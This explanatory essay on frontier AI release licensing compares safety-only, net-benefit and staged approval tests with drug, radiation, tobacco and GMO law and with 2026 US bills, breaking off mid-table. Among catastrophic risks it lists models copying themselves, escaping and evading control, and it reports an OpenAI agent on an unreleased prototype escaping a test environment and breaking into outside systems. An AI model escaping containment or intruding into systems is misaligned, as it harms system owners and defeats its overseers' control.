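# Who should have to justify the benefits of a frontier AI model before it is released

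## What a release licence decides and who must prove what

A release licence is official permission that a developer must obtain before making an AI model available to others. Proposals for these licences cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Most borrow from drug law. In the United States, a company may not sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has examined the results of clinical trials and approved it. Since 2017, a number of lawyers, computer scientists and AI executives have called for a similar requirement for AI.

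Supporters of licensing disagree over what a developer should have to prove. Some want evidence that a model will do more good than harm, while others want evidence only that it is not too dangerous and would leave buyers to judge its usefulness. Opponents of licensing would let developers release models freely and have courts and regulators deal with harms as they appear. Other proposals would widen permission in steps, from a few users to everybody, as evidence comes in.

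### Which models, and what counts as release

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines frontier models as highly capable foundation models (models trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks) that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety on a large scale. Its examples include letting a non-expert make a biological weapon and evading human control. The definition deliberately says "could" because a regulator has to decide which models to examine before anyone has proof that they are dangerous. The paper suggests a very large amount of training computation as a first filter, and concedes that its definition is still too loose for legal use.

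The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The White House's voluntary scheme of June 2026 will instead select models by capability, using a classified benchmark described in Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. With a computation threshold, a developer knows before training begins whether the rules will cover it, but the threshold misses models that reach the same ability with less computation through better data or algorithms. A benchmark catches those models, but only after they have been trained.

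Release comes in degrees. A developer can use a model only inside the company, for instance to write software, or give access to a few chosen partners. It can open the model to the public through a chatbot or an API (a connection over which other firms' programs send requests). The model then stays on the developer's servers, and the developer can alter it or switch it off. Or the developer can publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone can then copy the model, run it and remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies.

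The legislature decides which of these steps needs a licence. The June 2026 order already treats limited access as a separate step. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models* reports that the government sees a model before the developer gives it to "other trusted partners". The choice matters most for open weights, because a regulator can shut down a wrongly licensed chatbot by withdrawing its licence but cannot, for practical purposes, recall weights that people have already downloaded.

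### What a licence adds to ordinary law

At a US Senate hearing on AI in May 2023, Senator Lindsey Graham listed three ways a country can protect consumers from a product: statutes, lawsuits and agencies. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, he preferred an agency that can issue a licence and take it away, and he compared AI with nuclear power, where nobody may build a plant without a licence. Most statutes and the law of damages let a developer release a model without prior approval, and somebody else must then show a breach or an injury. A licence requires the developer to wait for approval, even if nobody can name a law that it has broken.

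Existing law can stop a model too. In June 2026 US export restrictions halted access to two models from the AI company Anthropic, which restored access on 1 July after the government lifted the restrictions (dates from The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*). But the government had to act to stop those models, whereas a licence keeps a model off the market until the agency approves it.

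*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) uses the term approval regulation for a regime in which the regulator requires a firm to run tests before it takes a further step, such as selling a product, and then uses the results to decide whether the firm may proceed. Testing rules without this veto are common. President Biden's 2023 executive order, for example, required developers to report certain test results but did not make release depend on them. Under a veto, a firm tests more and follows the regulator's methods more closely, because the regulator probably sets a higher bar for launch than the firm would set for itself. The firm also has reason to stay on good terms with the regulator because it will need approval for future products. Most of the cost to the firm comes from the experiments, and little from the decision itself.

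The licensing rule largely determines what evidence exists. If the rule concerns only danger, developers will produce many studies of danger and will have no regulatory reason to find out whether the model makes anyone better off.

### Safety, efficacy, benefit and net benefit

According to the law firm Mintz (2018), the FDA's traditional review of a medical device assesses whether the product is safe and effective and whether its benefits outweigh its risks. For AI, it helps to separate these questions a little further.

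Suppose a developer sells a model as a mathematics tutor for schoolchildren. The model is safe if its risks are acceptable, so it must not, for example, coax a child into self-harm. It has efficacy if it does what the developer claims, which here means explaining fractions correctly and at the right level. It brings a benefit if someone ends up better off, for example if pupils learn more mathematics than they would have from ordinary lessons. Efficacy does not guarantee a benefit, because every explanation could be correct while the pupils copy out the answers and learn nothing. Net benefit is benefits minus harms across everybody, including people who never used the product. If fraudsters use the same model to write convincing letters to pensioners, the victims' losses count against the pupils' gains.

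A model may be dangerous and still worth having, or harmless and useless. Doctors give chemotherapy, for example, even though it poisons the patient, because the tumour would do more harm. A safety-only test is a licensing rule based only on risk, so the acceptable level of risk has to be set without considering a particular model's benefits. A net-benefit test, under which expected benefits must exceed expected harms, allows greater risk in return for greater benefits, but someone has to estimate both.

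A regulator can test efficacy only for a claimed use, and the developer of a general-purpose model may not claim any particular one. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay against pre-approval, argues that a pill has one specific use for which its maker designs and tests it, while an AI model has indefinitely many. This objection is stronger against a test of efficacy or benefit than against a safety-only test, because a regulator can check whether a model helps with making bioweapons without knowing what else people will do with it.

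### Burden of proof and standard of proof

The burden of proof determines who loses if the evidence is missing or inconclusive. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be to meet that burden. People often confuse the two.

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a new model helps untrained people carry out a difficult laboratory procedure of the kind a bioweapon would require. Twenty volunteers get the model and twenty others get only a search engine. Five succeed with the model and three without it. With groups this small, the result is consistent with a model that gives no help and with one that would help six more people in every twenty succeed. Because the result doesn't settle the question, the model stays unreleased if the developer has to show that it gives no dangerous help, and is released if the government has to show that it does.

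Under either rule, the regulator would have stopped the model if eighteen people had succeeded with it and three without it. The model would have passed this test under both rules if a trial with thousands of volunteers had found no difference. So the burden of proof decides the outcome only when the evidence is inconclusive or when nobody runs the trial because it is too slow or expensive. Such cases may be a large share of the total for frontier models.

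A higher standard of proof makes more results inconclusive, so the burden of proof settles the matter more often. If "more likely than not" is enough, the government might win with a result of five against three, because that result leans towards danger. It could not win with the same result if it needed something close to the certainty of a criminal conviction.

A legislature can decide who must prove the case separately from how strong the proof must be. The FDA's accelerated pathways, which Marks criticises in *Automating FDA Regulation*, still require the company to prove its case but accept weaker evidence, such as a laboratory measure that stands in for patients' survival, and the agency promises closer scrutiny after sale. A law can also put the burden on the state and set the standard high. Under the draft bill that Anthropic has pitched to Congress, the Commerce Department would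 have to ask a judge to halt a model, and the risk would have to be imminent and catastrophic, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

In these terms the four positions compare as follows.

| Position | What to show | Who shows it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of benefit first | Expected benefits exceed expected harms | The developer | Before release |
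| Proof of safety only | Risks are acceptable, whatever good the model may do | The developer, usually with outside testers | Before release |
| Release first | The model has done harm, breaks a law or poses a serious danger | The government or the injured person | After release |
| Staged authorisation | Enough safety, and in some versions enough benefit, to justify the next step | The developer, with evidence from actual use | Before each widening of access, and for as long as the permission lasts |

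Almost the only difference between requiring proof of benefit before release and requiring proof of safety alone is what the developer has to show. The slogan "an FDA for AI" causes so much confusion because it can mean either.

### From Tutt to the 2026 bills

Early licensing proposals were already ambiguous about whether developers must prove safety or net benefit. Andrew Tutt's *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017) dealt with machine-learning systems, such as self-driving cars, whose failures even their makers could not explain. IBM's engineers could only guess why Watson, their quiz-playing program, had answered "Toronto" under the heading "U.S. Cities". Tutt, a government lawyer, thought that damages suits and criminal law would be inadequate for such products. He wanted a federal agency to approve certain complex and dangerous algorithms only on proof that they were safe and effective for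 their intended use, with satisfactory measures against misuse. That standard goes beyond safety but does not expressly require net benefit. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor and AI researcher, told a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023 that nobody yet knew whether the benefits of AI would outweigh the risks, and later proposed that licence applicants should have to "say why the benefits outweigh the harms". Yet when a senator pressed him for specific rules, his first was a "safety review" before widespread deployment. The phrase that later papers quote, an FDA-like regime "balancing risks and benefits", comes from his written answers the following month, *Replies to Senate Queries* (2023), which also proposed simple registration for small research deployments and much heavier scrutiny for large ones. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the same hearing that he also wanted a licensing agency,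 but his conditions were independent audits and tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape. Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred rules for particular uses and saw no need for a new agency.

Papers published in 2023 and 2024 made the slogan specific enough to debate. Anderljung and colleagues treated a licence to deploy as one option for enforcing safety standards, and proposed no benefit test. The AI Now Institute, a research group, liked the prospect of companies having to vet their systems for efficacy as well as harm, but worried about box-ticking and about industry capturing the agency. The views it collected include that of Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, who called licensing a recipe for "technological stagnation". Carpenter and Ezell complained that the debate had relied on "vague metaphors" and set out what drug approval depends on, including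 an identifiable product, side effects of known kinds and tests that the regulator can observe. They found frontier AI a poor fit on several counts, but did not rule approval out. Licensing returned to the US agenda in 2026. The June executive order expressly excluded any mandatory licence, according to Infosecurity Magazine, but OpenAI was by then calling for mandatory government testing of the most powerful models before release, The Decoder reported. In September, Senate negotiators wanted a power to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). After the Democrats won both chambers in November, a business group asked for government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). All of these 2026 proposals, as reported, concern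 danger, and none would require a developer to show that its model has any benefit.

As of early December 2026, no federal statute requires a licence to release a frontier model domestically. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes states acting without comprehensive federal legislation, and the accord that six technology chiefs signed with President Trump in September is voluntary. Several bills and drafts are circulating in Congress, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on which of their ideas could become law.

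## The case for proving benefits before release

Nobody can show that a frontier model will do no harm. Some users will trust a wrong answer, and some fraudsters will use the model to write more convincing letters. A regulator that refused every model that might hurt somebody would refuse them all, so it has to decide which harms are worth accepting. The case for requiring proof of benefit is that the regulator can't make that decision without evidence of what the model's benefits are.

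Suppose two models would each help fraudsters steal about $10 million a year, but one would save hospitals $50 million in clerical work and the other only $2 million. Under a safety-only test, a regulator would have to approve both or refuse both, although the public gains from the first and loses from the second. The regulator can tell them apart only with evidence of benefit. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) likewise argues that AI will always carry potential harms, so regulators must ask whether the benefits outweigh them. It adds that clear evidence of specific benefits is missing.

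Supporters want the developer to supply evidence of a model's benefits because it can usually do so most easily. It has the model before anyone else, chooses who gets early access and can build a trial into that access. The law professors Malgieri and Pasquale (2023) add in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* that developers often have far more resources than the authorities that supervise them. The developer's advantage is smaller for benefits than for dangers, though. It can test in its own offices whether a model writes malicious code, but it needs a hospital's help to find out whether the model shortens waiting times.

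Developers may have little reason to study a model's benefits unless the law requires it. A careful trial costs money and may come out badly, and a good result also helps sell rival models that do much the same thing. The AI Now Institute cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who has written that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to study them. Medical Economics' *Medicine is flying blind on AI* (2025) gives a current example, from a report from a summit held by the medical journal *JAMA*. According to the report, nearly 90% of US health systems use some kind of AI, yet most of the tools enter practice with minimal testing, and little is known about their actual impact.

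Without a legal duty to show benefit, the evidence would probably be sparse and skewed in the developer's favor. Developers would still publish test scores and stories from satisfied customers, and academics would still run their own trials. But a developer chooses which of its results to publish, and it has little reason to count losses among people who never bought the product.

Supporters must also explain why companies should provide the evidence before release, since much of it would be easier to collect afterwards. The AI Now Institute argues that regulators have more leverage before release, because a company that cannot sell until the regulator is satisfied will do the studies, whereas a large technology company can treat a later fine as a business expense. Malgieri and Pasquale point to Italy in 2023, when the data protection authority acted against ChatGPT and against Replika, a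 companion chatbot. Many users had come to depend on these products and were distressed to lose them. Malgieri and Pasquale think the authority was right to act, but by then either choice would cause harm. Both points support any kind of check before release, including one for danger alone. The case for proving benefit depends on the earlier claims that a regulator cannot judge whether a risk is acceptable without knowing the benefits, and that nobody will find out what they are unless the law requires it.

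### Unlawful until justified

Authorities now generally presume that a company's AI is lawful and investigate when they suspect otherwise. In *From Transparency to Justification*, Malgieri and Pasquale (2022) proposed reversing this for high-risk systems, which they called "unlawfulness by default". Authorities would presume that a high-risk system was unlawful until its developer showed that it was acceptable, which lawyers call a rebuttable presumption.

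Malgieri and Pasquale take the idea from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which makes an organisation that processes personal data responsible for demonstrating that it follows the law's principles. They read this as a presumption that the processing is illegal until the organisation justifies it. However, the GDPR does not usually require permission first, so in practice an organisation may have to produce its proof only when an authority asks for it. Malgieri and Pasquale's licence would require proof before the sale.

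In the 2022 version, a developer assesses the risks of its own system and certifies the result. If the assessment puts the system in the high-risk class, the developer must ask a regulator for approval. In the 2023 article, the regulator grants a public authorisation after evaluating a written justification. The developer would publish the justification or a summary of it, so that people who think the system has wronged them can use it in a complaint or a lawsuit. Audits and licence renewals could follow, because a company might keep its promises only until it has the licence.

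Malgieri and Pasquale take their definition of "high-risk" from the list in what was then the draft EU AI Act. The list covers AI in products such as cars, lifts and medical devices, and AI used for purposes such as education, hiring, policing, border control and access to public benefits. They would begin with the most troubling practices of the largest companies, perhaps with systems that affect more than a million people. They would extend the duty to smaller companies gradually, if at all, but they resist a flat exemption by size because a start-up that scores students can do serious harm. The article is not quite consistent about scope, and in places it extends the duty to all AI systems.

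The developer has to show that its system meets requirements for security, non-discrimination, accuracy, appropriateness and correctability. The article gives these words their content mainly through the principles of the GDPR. Applied to a program that ranks job applicants, they come to roughly this:

- **Security:** outsiders cannot tamper with the ranking or steal the applicants' data.
- **Non-discrimination:** the program does not mark people down for their sex or ethnic origin.
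- **Accuracy:** the data are correct, and the method suits the purpose and gives accurate results.
- **Appropriateness:** the program uses only information that bears on the job, and so ignores an applicant's religion or the chance that she will take maternity leave.
- **Correctability:** a rejected applicant can contest the result and have a person look at it again.

A program could meet all these requirements and still benefit nobody. For example, it might rank applicants only as well as the cheap questionnaire it replaced. The developer does not have to compare it with the questionnaire, add up the gains and losses, or show that the employer or the applicants end up better off. The accuracy requirement comes closest, because a method that suits its purpose has efficacy, but as with the mathematics tutor in the previous section, efficacy can fail to produce a benefit. Malgieri and Pasquale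 distinguish a decision-maker's primary goals, such as a business objective, from the legal and ethical constraints on pursuing them. Their five requirements are constraints, and a net-benefit test would have to examine the goals as well.

Under their scheme, the regulator considers benefit when deciding which purposes to license. They describe a study in which researchers found signs of Parkinson's disease in the way people moved a mouse while using Bing. A health provider could get a licence to use this inference for early diagnosis, but a company that meant to discriminate against the sick could not. They would likewise consider facial recognition for finding terrorists but not for ticketing speeding drivers. The regulator judges the worth of a whole category of use, and the developer never has to measure the benefit. The scheme therefore suits products with a known purpose. It would mostly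 apply to a frontier model later, when somebody builds the model into a hiring program or a diagnostic tool.

### Disagreement about efficacy as an entry point

The AI Now Institute's *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation?* (2024) is a memo on a meeting of experts on medicine, law and AI. It calls the lack of agreement about what efficacy means for AI "a powerful entry point for regulating AI", rather than a reason for regulators to wait.

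The argument is based on how drug regulation developed. Before a trial, FDA staff and the drug company agree on an end point, the result that will count as success. Companies have a reason to work out such measures because they need approval. On this view, the AI industry lacks agreed measures of benefit partly because nobody has had to agree on any. Once a regulator asks a developer what its product is for and how anyone could tell whether it works, the developer has to commit to an answer.

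The institute contrasts this with red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Red-teamers look only for risks, and the company usually chooses the methods and measures. A model can get excellent red-teaming results without anyone having checked whether it does its job.

A duty to show efficacy could pose what the memo calls an "existential challenge" to uses of AI for which nobody has a sound method of confirming the supposed benefits. The memo also notes that researchers have widely failed to reproduce published findings in machine learning. If the developer bears the burden of proof, such products stay off the market. This rightly excludes useless products, but it also excludes products that work but whose effects are hard to measure, because the burden of proof alone cannot distinguish the two.

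The institute's recommendations are milder than its argument. It would require developers to explain how a system works, which problem it addresses and what benefits it offers, which is less than proving those benefits. It takes no position on whether the United States needs a new AI agency, and the memo also records that the experts did not always agree. The institute thinks the FDA's methods work best for a finished application with a known use and do not transfer well to frontier models. For the underlying models, it asks at least for clear documentation, including of the training data, so that others can evaluate what they build on top.

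US law already imposes a weaker duty to justify benefits. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising, can ask a company for evidence to support its public claims about its AI. But if a developer promises only a "helpful assistant", the commission has very little to check.

The two most developed of these arguments concern particular uses of AI, and neither includes a net-benefit test for releasing a frontier model. The closest proposal covered so far is Marcus's demand that licence applicants explain why the benefits outweigh the harms, but he never turned it into a detailed rule. A legislature that wanted such a rule would have to borrow from other fields.

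### Laws that already demand a benefit

Since 1938, US drug makers have had to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. In 1962, Congress also required evidence of effectiveness, after the drug thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in other countries. Under the amended law, the FDA must refuse to approve a drug if there is no "substantial evidence" that it will have "the effect it purports or is represented to have" under the conditions on its label. The evidence must come from "adequate and well-controlled investigations", including trials on patients, and qualified experts must be able to conclude from it that the drug works.

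The 1962 drug rule formally requires proof that a drug works for a claimed use. FDA staff also decide whether that effect justifies the drug's risks, so the review works much like a net-benefit test for the people who take the drug. Doctors may then prescribe an approved drug for other conditions, so the law accepts many uses whose benefit nobody has proved. A similar rule for AI could let a developer prove one valuable use of a model and leave the public to find the rest, but the proven use of a frontier model might be a tiny share of what people do with it. Critics also blame the 1962 rule for delaying useful drugs.

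The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose recommendations underlie most national law on radiation protection, holds that any decision that changes people's exposure to radiation should "do more good than harm", a principle it calls justification. The United Kingdom put this principle into the Justification of Practices Involving Ionising Radiation Regulations 2004. Nobody may begin a new class or type of practice involving ionising radiation until the government has found it justified by its "economic, social or other benefits in relation to the health detriment" it may cause. In 2010, the energy secretary found two nuclear reactor designs justified, mainly because he judged that secure, low-carbon electricity outweighed a small risk to health.

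This is a true net-benefit test, and it covers everybody. It applies to a class of practice, so operators don't have to justify each new power station separately, although each still needs its own safety licences. The government can reopen an old decision if there is important new evidence about a practice's efficacy or consequences. For AI, this would mean deciding once whether a kind of model is worth having, then testing individual models for safety. Proving benefits would take much less work, but the regulator would not find out whether a particular model was beneficial.

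Under Norway's Gene Technology Act of 1993, the authorities may approve the release of a genetically modified organism only if it poses no risk of harm to health or the environment. They must also give considerable weight to whether the release will be of "benefit to society" and whether it will promote sustainable development. Norwegian rules break this down into questions such as whether there is demand for the product, whether it helps solve a social problem and whether it is better than what people can already buy.

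The Norwegian law requires a product to pass a benefit test as well as a safety test, so a harmless product may be rejected because society doesn't need it. Unlike with chemotherapy, a product's benefits cannot compensate for its dangers. The law would be the strictest of these regimes if applied to frontier models, and it would block a safe model that did only what existing models already do.

Since 2009, US law has required companies to obtain FDA authorisation for new tobacco products. The requirement first covered cigarettes, roll-your-own tobacco and smokeless tobacco, and the FDA extended it to e-cigarettes in 2016. A company must show that selling its product would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The FDA considers the risks and benefits to "the population as a whole", including people who do not use tobacco. It must estimate whether the product will make current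 tobacco users more or less likely to stop and other people more or less likely to start.

US tobacco law may be the most useful precedent for AI because it considers a product's effects on non-users as well as users. A sweet-flavoured e-cigarette may help a 50-year-old smoker quit, but it may also attract a 15-year-old who would never have smoked. The FDA has refused many such products because their makers had not shown enough extra help for adult smokers to outweigh the appeal to young people. Some makers complained that the agency had changed its evidence requirements. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected their main argument in 2025, but the dispute shows that a broad benefit standard can leave applicants unsure what evidence they need.

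The closest existing rule for AI covers the US government's own use of it. In March 2024, the Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-24-10, which covered federal agencies' use of AI that could affect people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency had to document its intended purpose and expected benefit. The agency had to support these with specific measures, such as lower costs or shorter waiting times, or with a qualitative analysis if it could not quantify the benefit. It also had to show that AI suited the task better than the alternatives, and it was not supposed to use the system if the benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" the risks. The Trump administration replaced the memorandum in April 2025 with M-25-21, which still requires agencies to set out the purpose and expected benefit of "high-impact" AI in an impact assessment.

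M-24-10 contained a net-benefit test and, unlike Malgieri and Pasquale's five requirements, a comparison with alternatives. But it put the burden of proof on the agency that wanted to use the system, and let that same agency decide whether the test was met. The developer did not have to prove anything to sell the system. This arrangement makes some sense, since a benefits office has information about its queues that an AI company lacks. That information also weakens the claim that the developer can always provide evidence most easily.

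Most regimes of this kind spare products that are already in use. The tobacco rule does not cover products on the US market in February 2007, so ordinary cigarettes stayed on sale while e-cigarettes had to prove their benefits. US law on medical devices lets many makers show only that a new device resembles an earlier one. Clinical Research News' *Global Effort to Overhaul Regulatory Framework for AI Medical Devices* (2026) reports that researchers traced one recent approval through a chain of these resemblances to a device already on sale when the modern system began in 1976. Rodrigo Gameiro, one of the researchers, said that nobody knew when anyone had last thoroughly assessed the evidence that it worked.

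AI developers release new versions of their models every few months, so a similar shortcut would be tempting. If each model could rely on its similarity to the previous one, developers would soon not have to prove benefit in practice. Without a shortcut, they would have to run new trials for every version, and some of the trials would finish after the version was out of date.

### Whether buyers already judge benefit

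Opponents can reply that customers already judge whether a model is useful. A company that pays for a model and gets nothing from it will cancel the subscription. The company knows its own business better than any official does, and if it makes a mistake, it mainly loses its own money. On this view, the regulator should protect people who cannot protect themselves and leave usefulness to the market.

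People can judge for themselves whether AI helps with much of what they use it for. Someone who uses a model to tidy up an email can see at once whether the email is better, and she would learn nothing new from a government trial.

The reply is weaker when the effect is slow or hard to see. Doctors are expert buyers with a professional duty to their patients, and they still prescribed ineffective medicines for decades. After 1962 the FDA had to review drugs it had approved since 1938 on evidence of safety alone. By 1984 it had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective because they lacked good evidence that they did what their makers claimed. Hospitals now seem to be in a similar position with AI, which they have adopted widely with little measurement of its effects.

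The consequences may also fall on someone other than the buyer. The AI Now Institute distinguishes the users of a system, such as employers, banks and police forces, from the people they use it on. A landlord may like a program that screens tenants in seconds, but a family it wrongly rejects didn't choose the program and may never learn that it exists. The landlord's willingness to pay reflects his benefit but not the family's loss. Doctors and insurers can refuse a useless drug on a patient's behalf, but the institute finds few equivalents in AI.

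These answers justify a benefit test for tenant screening, hiring and diagnosis. They give weaker support for a test at the release of a frontier model, because people will use the same model to tidy emails and to screen tenants, and buyers can judge it well for one use and badly for the other. A supporter of proof before release would need to show that the uses buyers judge badly are common or harmful enough to justify delaying all the others.

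### Whose idea of benefit counts

A regulator can't add up benefits without deciding what counts as one. Some people would count the comfort a companion chatbot gives the lonely as a major benefit, while others would count it as a harm. If a model lets one clerk do the work of five, the employer and perhaps the customers benefit, but four clerks lose their jobs. Critics of a benefit test fear that officials would settle such questions for everybody.

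It is fair to worry that judging a model's benefits involves political choices. The AI Now Institute, for example, wants measures of efficacy that do not rest mainly on profit or growth and that take wider benefits to society into account. Many people would agree, but that is still a political choice. The institute acknowledges that even drug regulation, where the aims are much simpler, has a long history of disputes about values.

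Existing laws restrict who decides what counts as a benefit. In drug regulation, the company chooses the claim and the agency checks whether it is true. US tobacco law sets public health as the aim, so a smoker's enjoyment does not itself count as a benefit. British radiation law leaves the list of benefits open but gives the decision to ministers, whom Parliament can question. Each approach has a drawback for general-purpose AI. A developer that picks its own claim will pick one that is easy to prove. A single aim such as health would leave out most of what people want from a chatbot, and a minister with an open list could approve or refuse almost anything.

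A safety-only test also requires value judgements, since someone has to decide how much risk is too much and for whom. But it requires fewer of them, because most people agree that a model should not help make a bioweapon, while far fewer agree on what a good model is for.

In the United States, requiring a licence also raises a constitutional problem. Malgieri and Pasquale expect developers to claim that it violates free speech, and they respond by comparing it to a parade permit, which controls the time, place and manner of a march regardless of what the marchers believe. The comparison works reasonably well for security or correctability, which a regulator can check without judging what a model writes, but much less well for benefit. An official who approved a mathematics tutor but refused a model for writing satire, on the ground that society gains more from mathematics, would be judging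 the content.

A net-benefit test might not make regulators stricter. Malgieri and Pasquale observe that jobs and growth are often far easier to count than the damage from discrimination or disinformation. An agency comparing the two might have a large, well-documented figure in favor of release and only a written description of the possible harms. Under a fixed limit on risk, the developer could not use its revenue forecast to argue for a more dangerous model.

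## The case for proving safety only

A regulator that only limits risk can test a model without judging which of its uses society needs most. Supporters of a safety-only test also argue that the worst harms are few enough to list and test for, while nobody can list all the good uses of a general-purpose model. They add that in a liberal state, buyers should decide what is worth having.

The lists of harms in current US bills are short. The original *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced by Representative Jay Obernolte, defines a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must also contribute by helping somebody make a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control.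 A tester can test for each of these experimentally, for instance by putting the model in a sealed copy of a company's network and watching whether it breaks in.

Danger is also easier to establish than net benefit, because one example can be enough. If a model reliably guides beginners through making a dangerous virus, the regulator can refuse it without studying anything else. To find the net benefit, the regulator would have to estimate and add up the effects of every important use. But under a safety-only test, the developer has to show that the model is safe, and no single example can do that. Testers who fail to get dangerous help from a model may have asked in the wrong way. The argument is therefore much stronger when the government has to prove danger than when the developer has to prove safety.

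Lawmakers also keep the list short by excluding some harms. The FRONTIER Act's definition would not cover discrimination in hiring or the use of a model to write convincing scam letters to pensioners, even if losses from the scams ran to billions in total. These harms would be about as hard to add up as the benefits.

The liberal argument goes back to John Stuart Mill, who held in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may coerce a person only to prevent harm to others. A model that only disappoints its buyers harms nobody else, so on this view officials should not block its release. Some product regulation already works this way. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies a new aircraft design if it meets airworthiness standards, and does not consider whether airlines need it.

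This reasoning works well for risks that buyers accept for themselves, but catastrophic risks fall mostly on people who didn't buy the product. If the state lets a company expose them to even a small chance of an epidemic, they can fairly ask what they get in return, and the obvious answer is the model's benefits.

### Licences to develop and licences to deploy

Anderljung and colleagues outlined in 2023 what a safety-only licence might involve. They wanted the state to act before release because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a deployed model, and models spread quickly once somebody publishes or steals them.

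To get and keep a deployment licence, a developer would have to show that it had followed a set of safety standards. These would require it to assess the model's dangerous capabilities, let outsiders examine the model, base its decisions about whether and how to release the model on the results, and keep watching for new dangers afterwards. The developer would therefore be proving its compliance with a procedure as much as the model's safety.

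*Frontier AI Regulation* also considers requiring a licence to develop a model, not only to release it. Thieves could steal a dangerous model before its release, and a company's own staff usually use a model before the public does. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how an OpenAI agent, running partly on an unreleased prototype, escaped from a test environment and broke into outside systems, including those of the AI platform Hugging Face. A licence for public release would not have prevented the break-in, because OpenAI was still testing the prototype.

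One drawback of a development licence is that the regulator would have to decide before there was a finished model to test, so it could judge only the company's plans, security and past conduct. Anderljung and colleagues were cautious about both kinds of licence. They thought licensing the models of 2023 might burden developers out of proportion to the risk, and they would reserve licensing for activities that could cause large-scale harm and that weaker rules could not control.

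### Amodei's case for a power to block models

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks people ask the wrong question when they ask whether the benefits of AI are worth its risks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) compares this to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the chance instead depends on how developers train, test and safeguard their models and on what governments require of them. He accepts that nobody can reduce the risks to zero but thinks the right choices can make them "very small" (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

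If Amodei is right, a regulator that compared a model's benefits with its present risks might approve a dangerous model that the developer could have made safer. A fixed limit on risk would force the developer to make the model safer before releasing it.

Amodei's outline for a law has five parts, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026):

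- Companies would assess the risks before training advanced models or using them internally.
- Models would undergo independent safety tests, and the government could block those it judged unsafe.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like that of employees.
- A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.
- A company would have to reach set safety thresholds before it made its models more capable.

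Government agencies or licensed private testers would run the tests, and companies that followed the rules could still be sued for damage, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Anthropic has voluntarily started some of this in a weaker form, and plans to try a 14-day waiting period, for example.

All five parts concern danger, and Amodei would judge each model on its risks alone. He cites benefits only to defend AI as a whole. He rejects a general pause partly because he expects "great benefits" from the technology and partly because he fears authoritarian states would build it first.

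The plan depends on Amodei's claim that companies can make the risks very small. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he doubts that good engineering and moderate caution will be enough for much more powerful ones. Representative Greg Casar, who shares this doubt, has proposed a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control". If they are right, a regulator that applied a strict limit on risk would have to refuse every such model, however useful, and its case-by-case decisions would have the same effect as Casar's ban.

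### Who would have to prove what in the American proposals

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main bills on frontier AI that were before Congress in early December 2026. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system that requires approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would also let the government block dangerous models, but contains no binding federal safety standards.

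Other proposals give oversight to different bodies. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would have the National Security Agency (NSA) review models, according to the news site MeriTalk. Representative Pramila Jayapal has published a framework, not yet a bill, under which AI companies would need public charters like those of national banks. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that Congress itself would have to charter any company worth $1 billion or more. Anthropic's draft bill, which the company circulated privately before Amodei's essay, would give the decision to a court.

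| Proposal | Trigger | What to show | Who shows it | If the government is silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Release of an advanced model | Enough safety to win approval | The developer, with outside verifiers | The model stays unreleased |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Use of a frontier model inside or outside the company | That the model meets government safety standards | The developer, tested by government evaluators | Release can probably go ahead, since the Secretary must act to block it |
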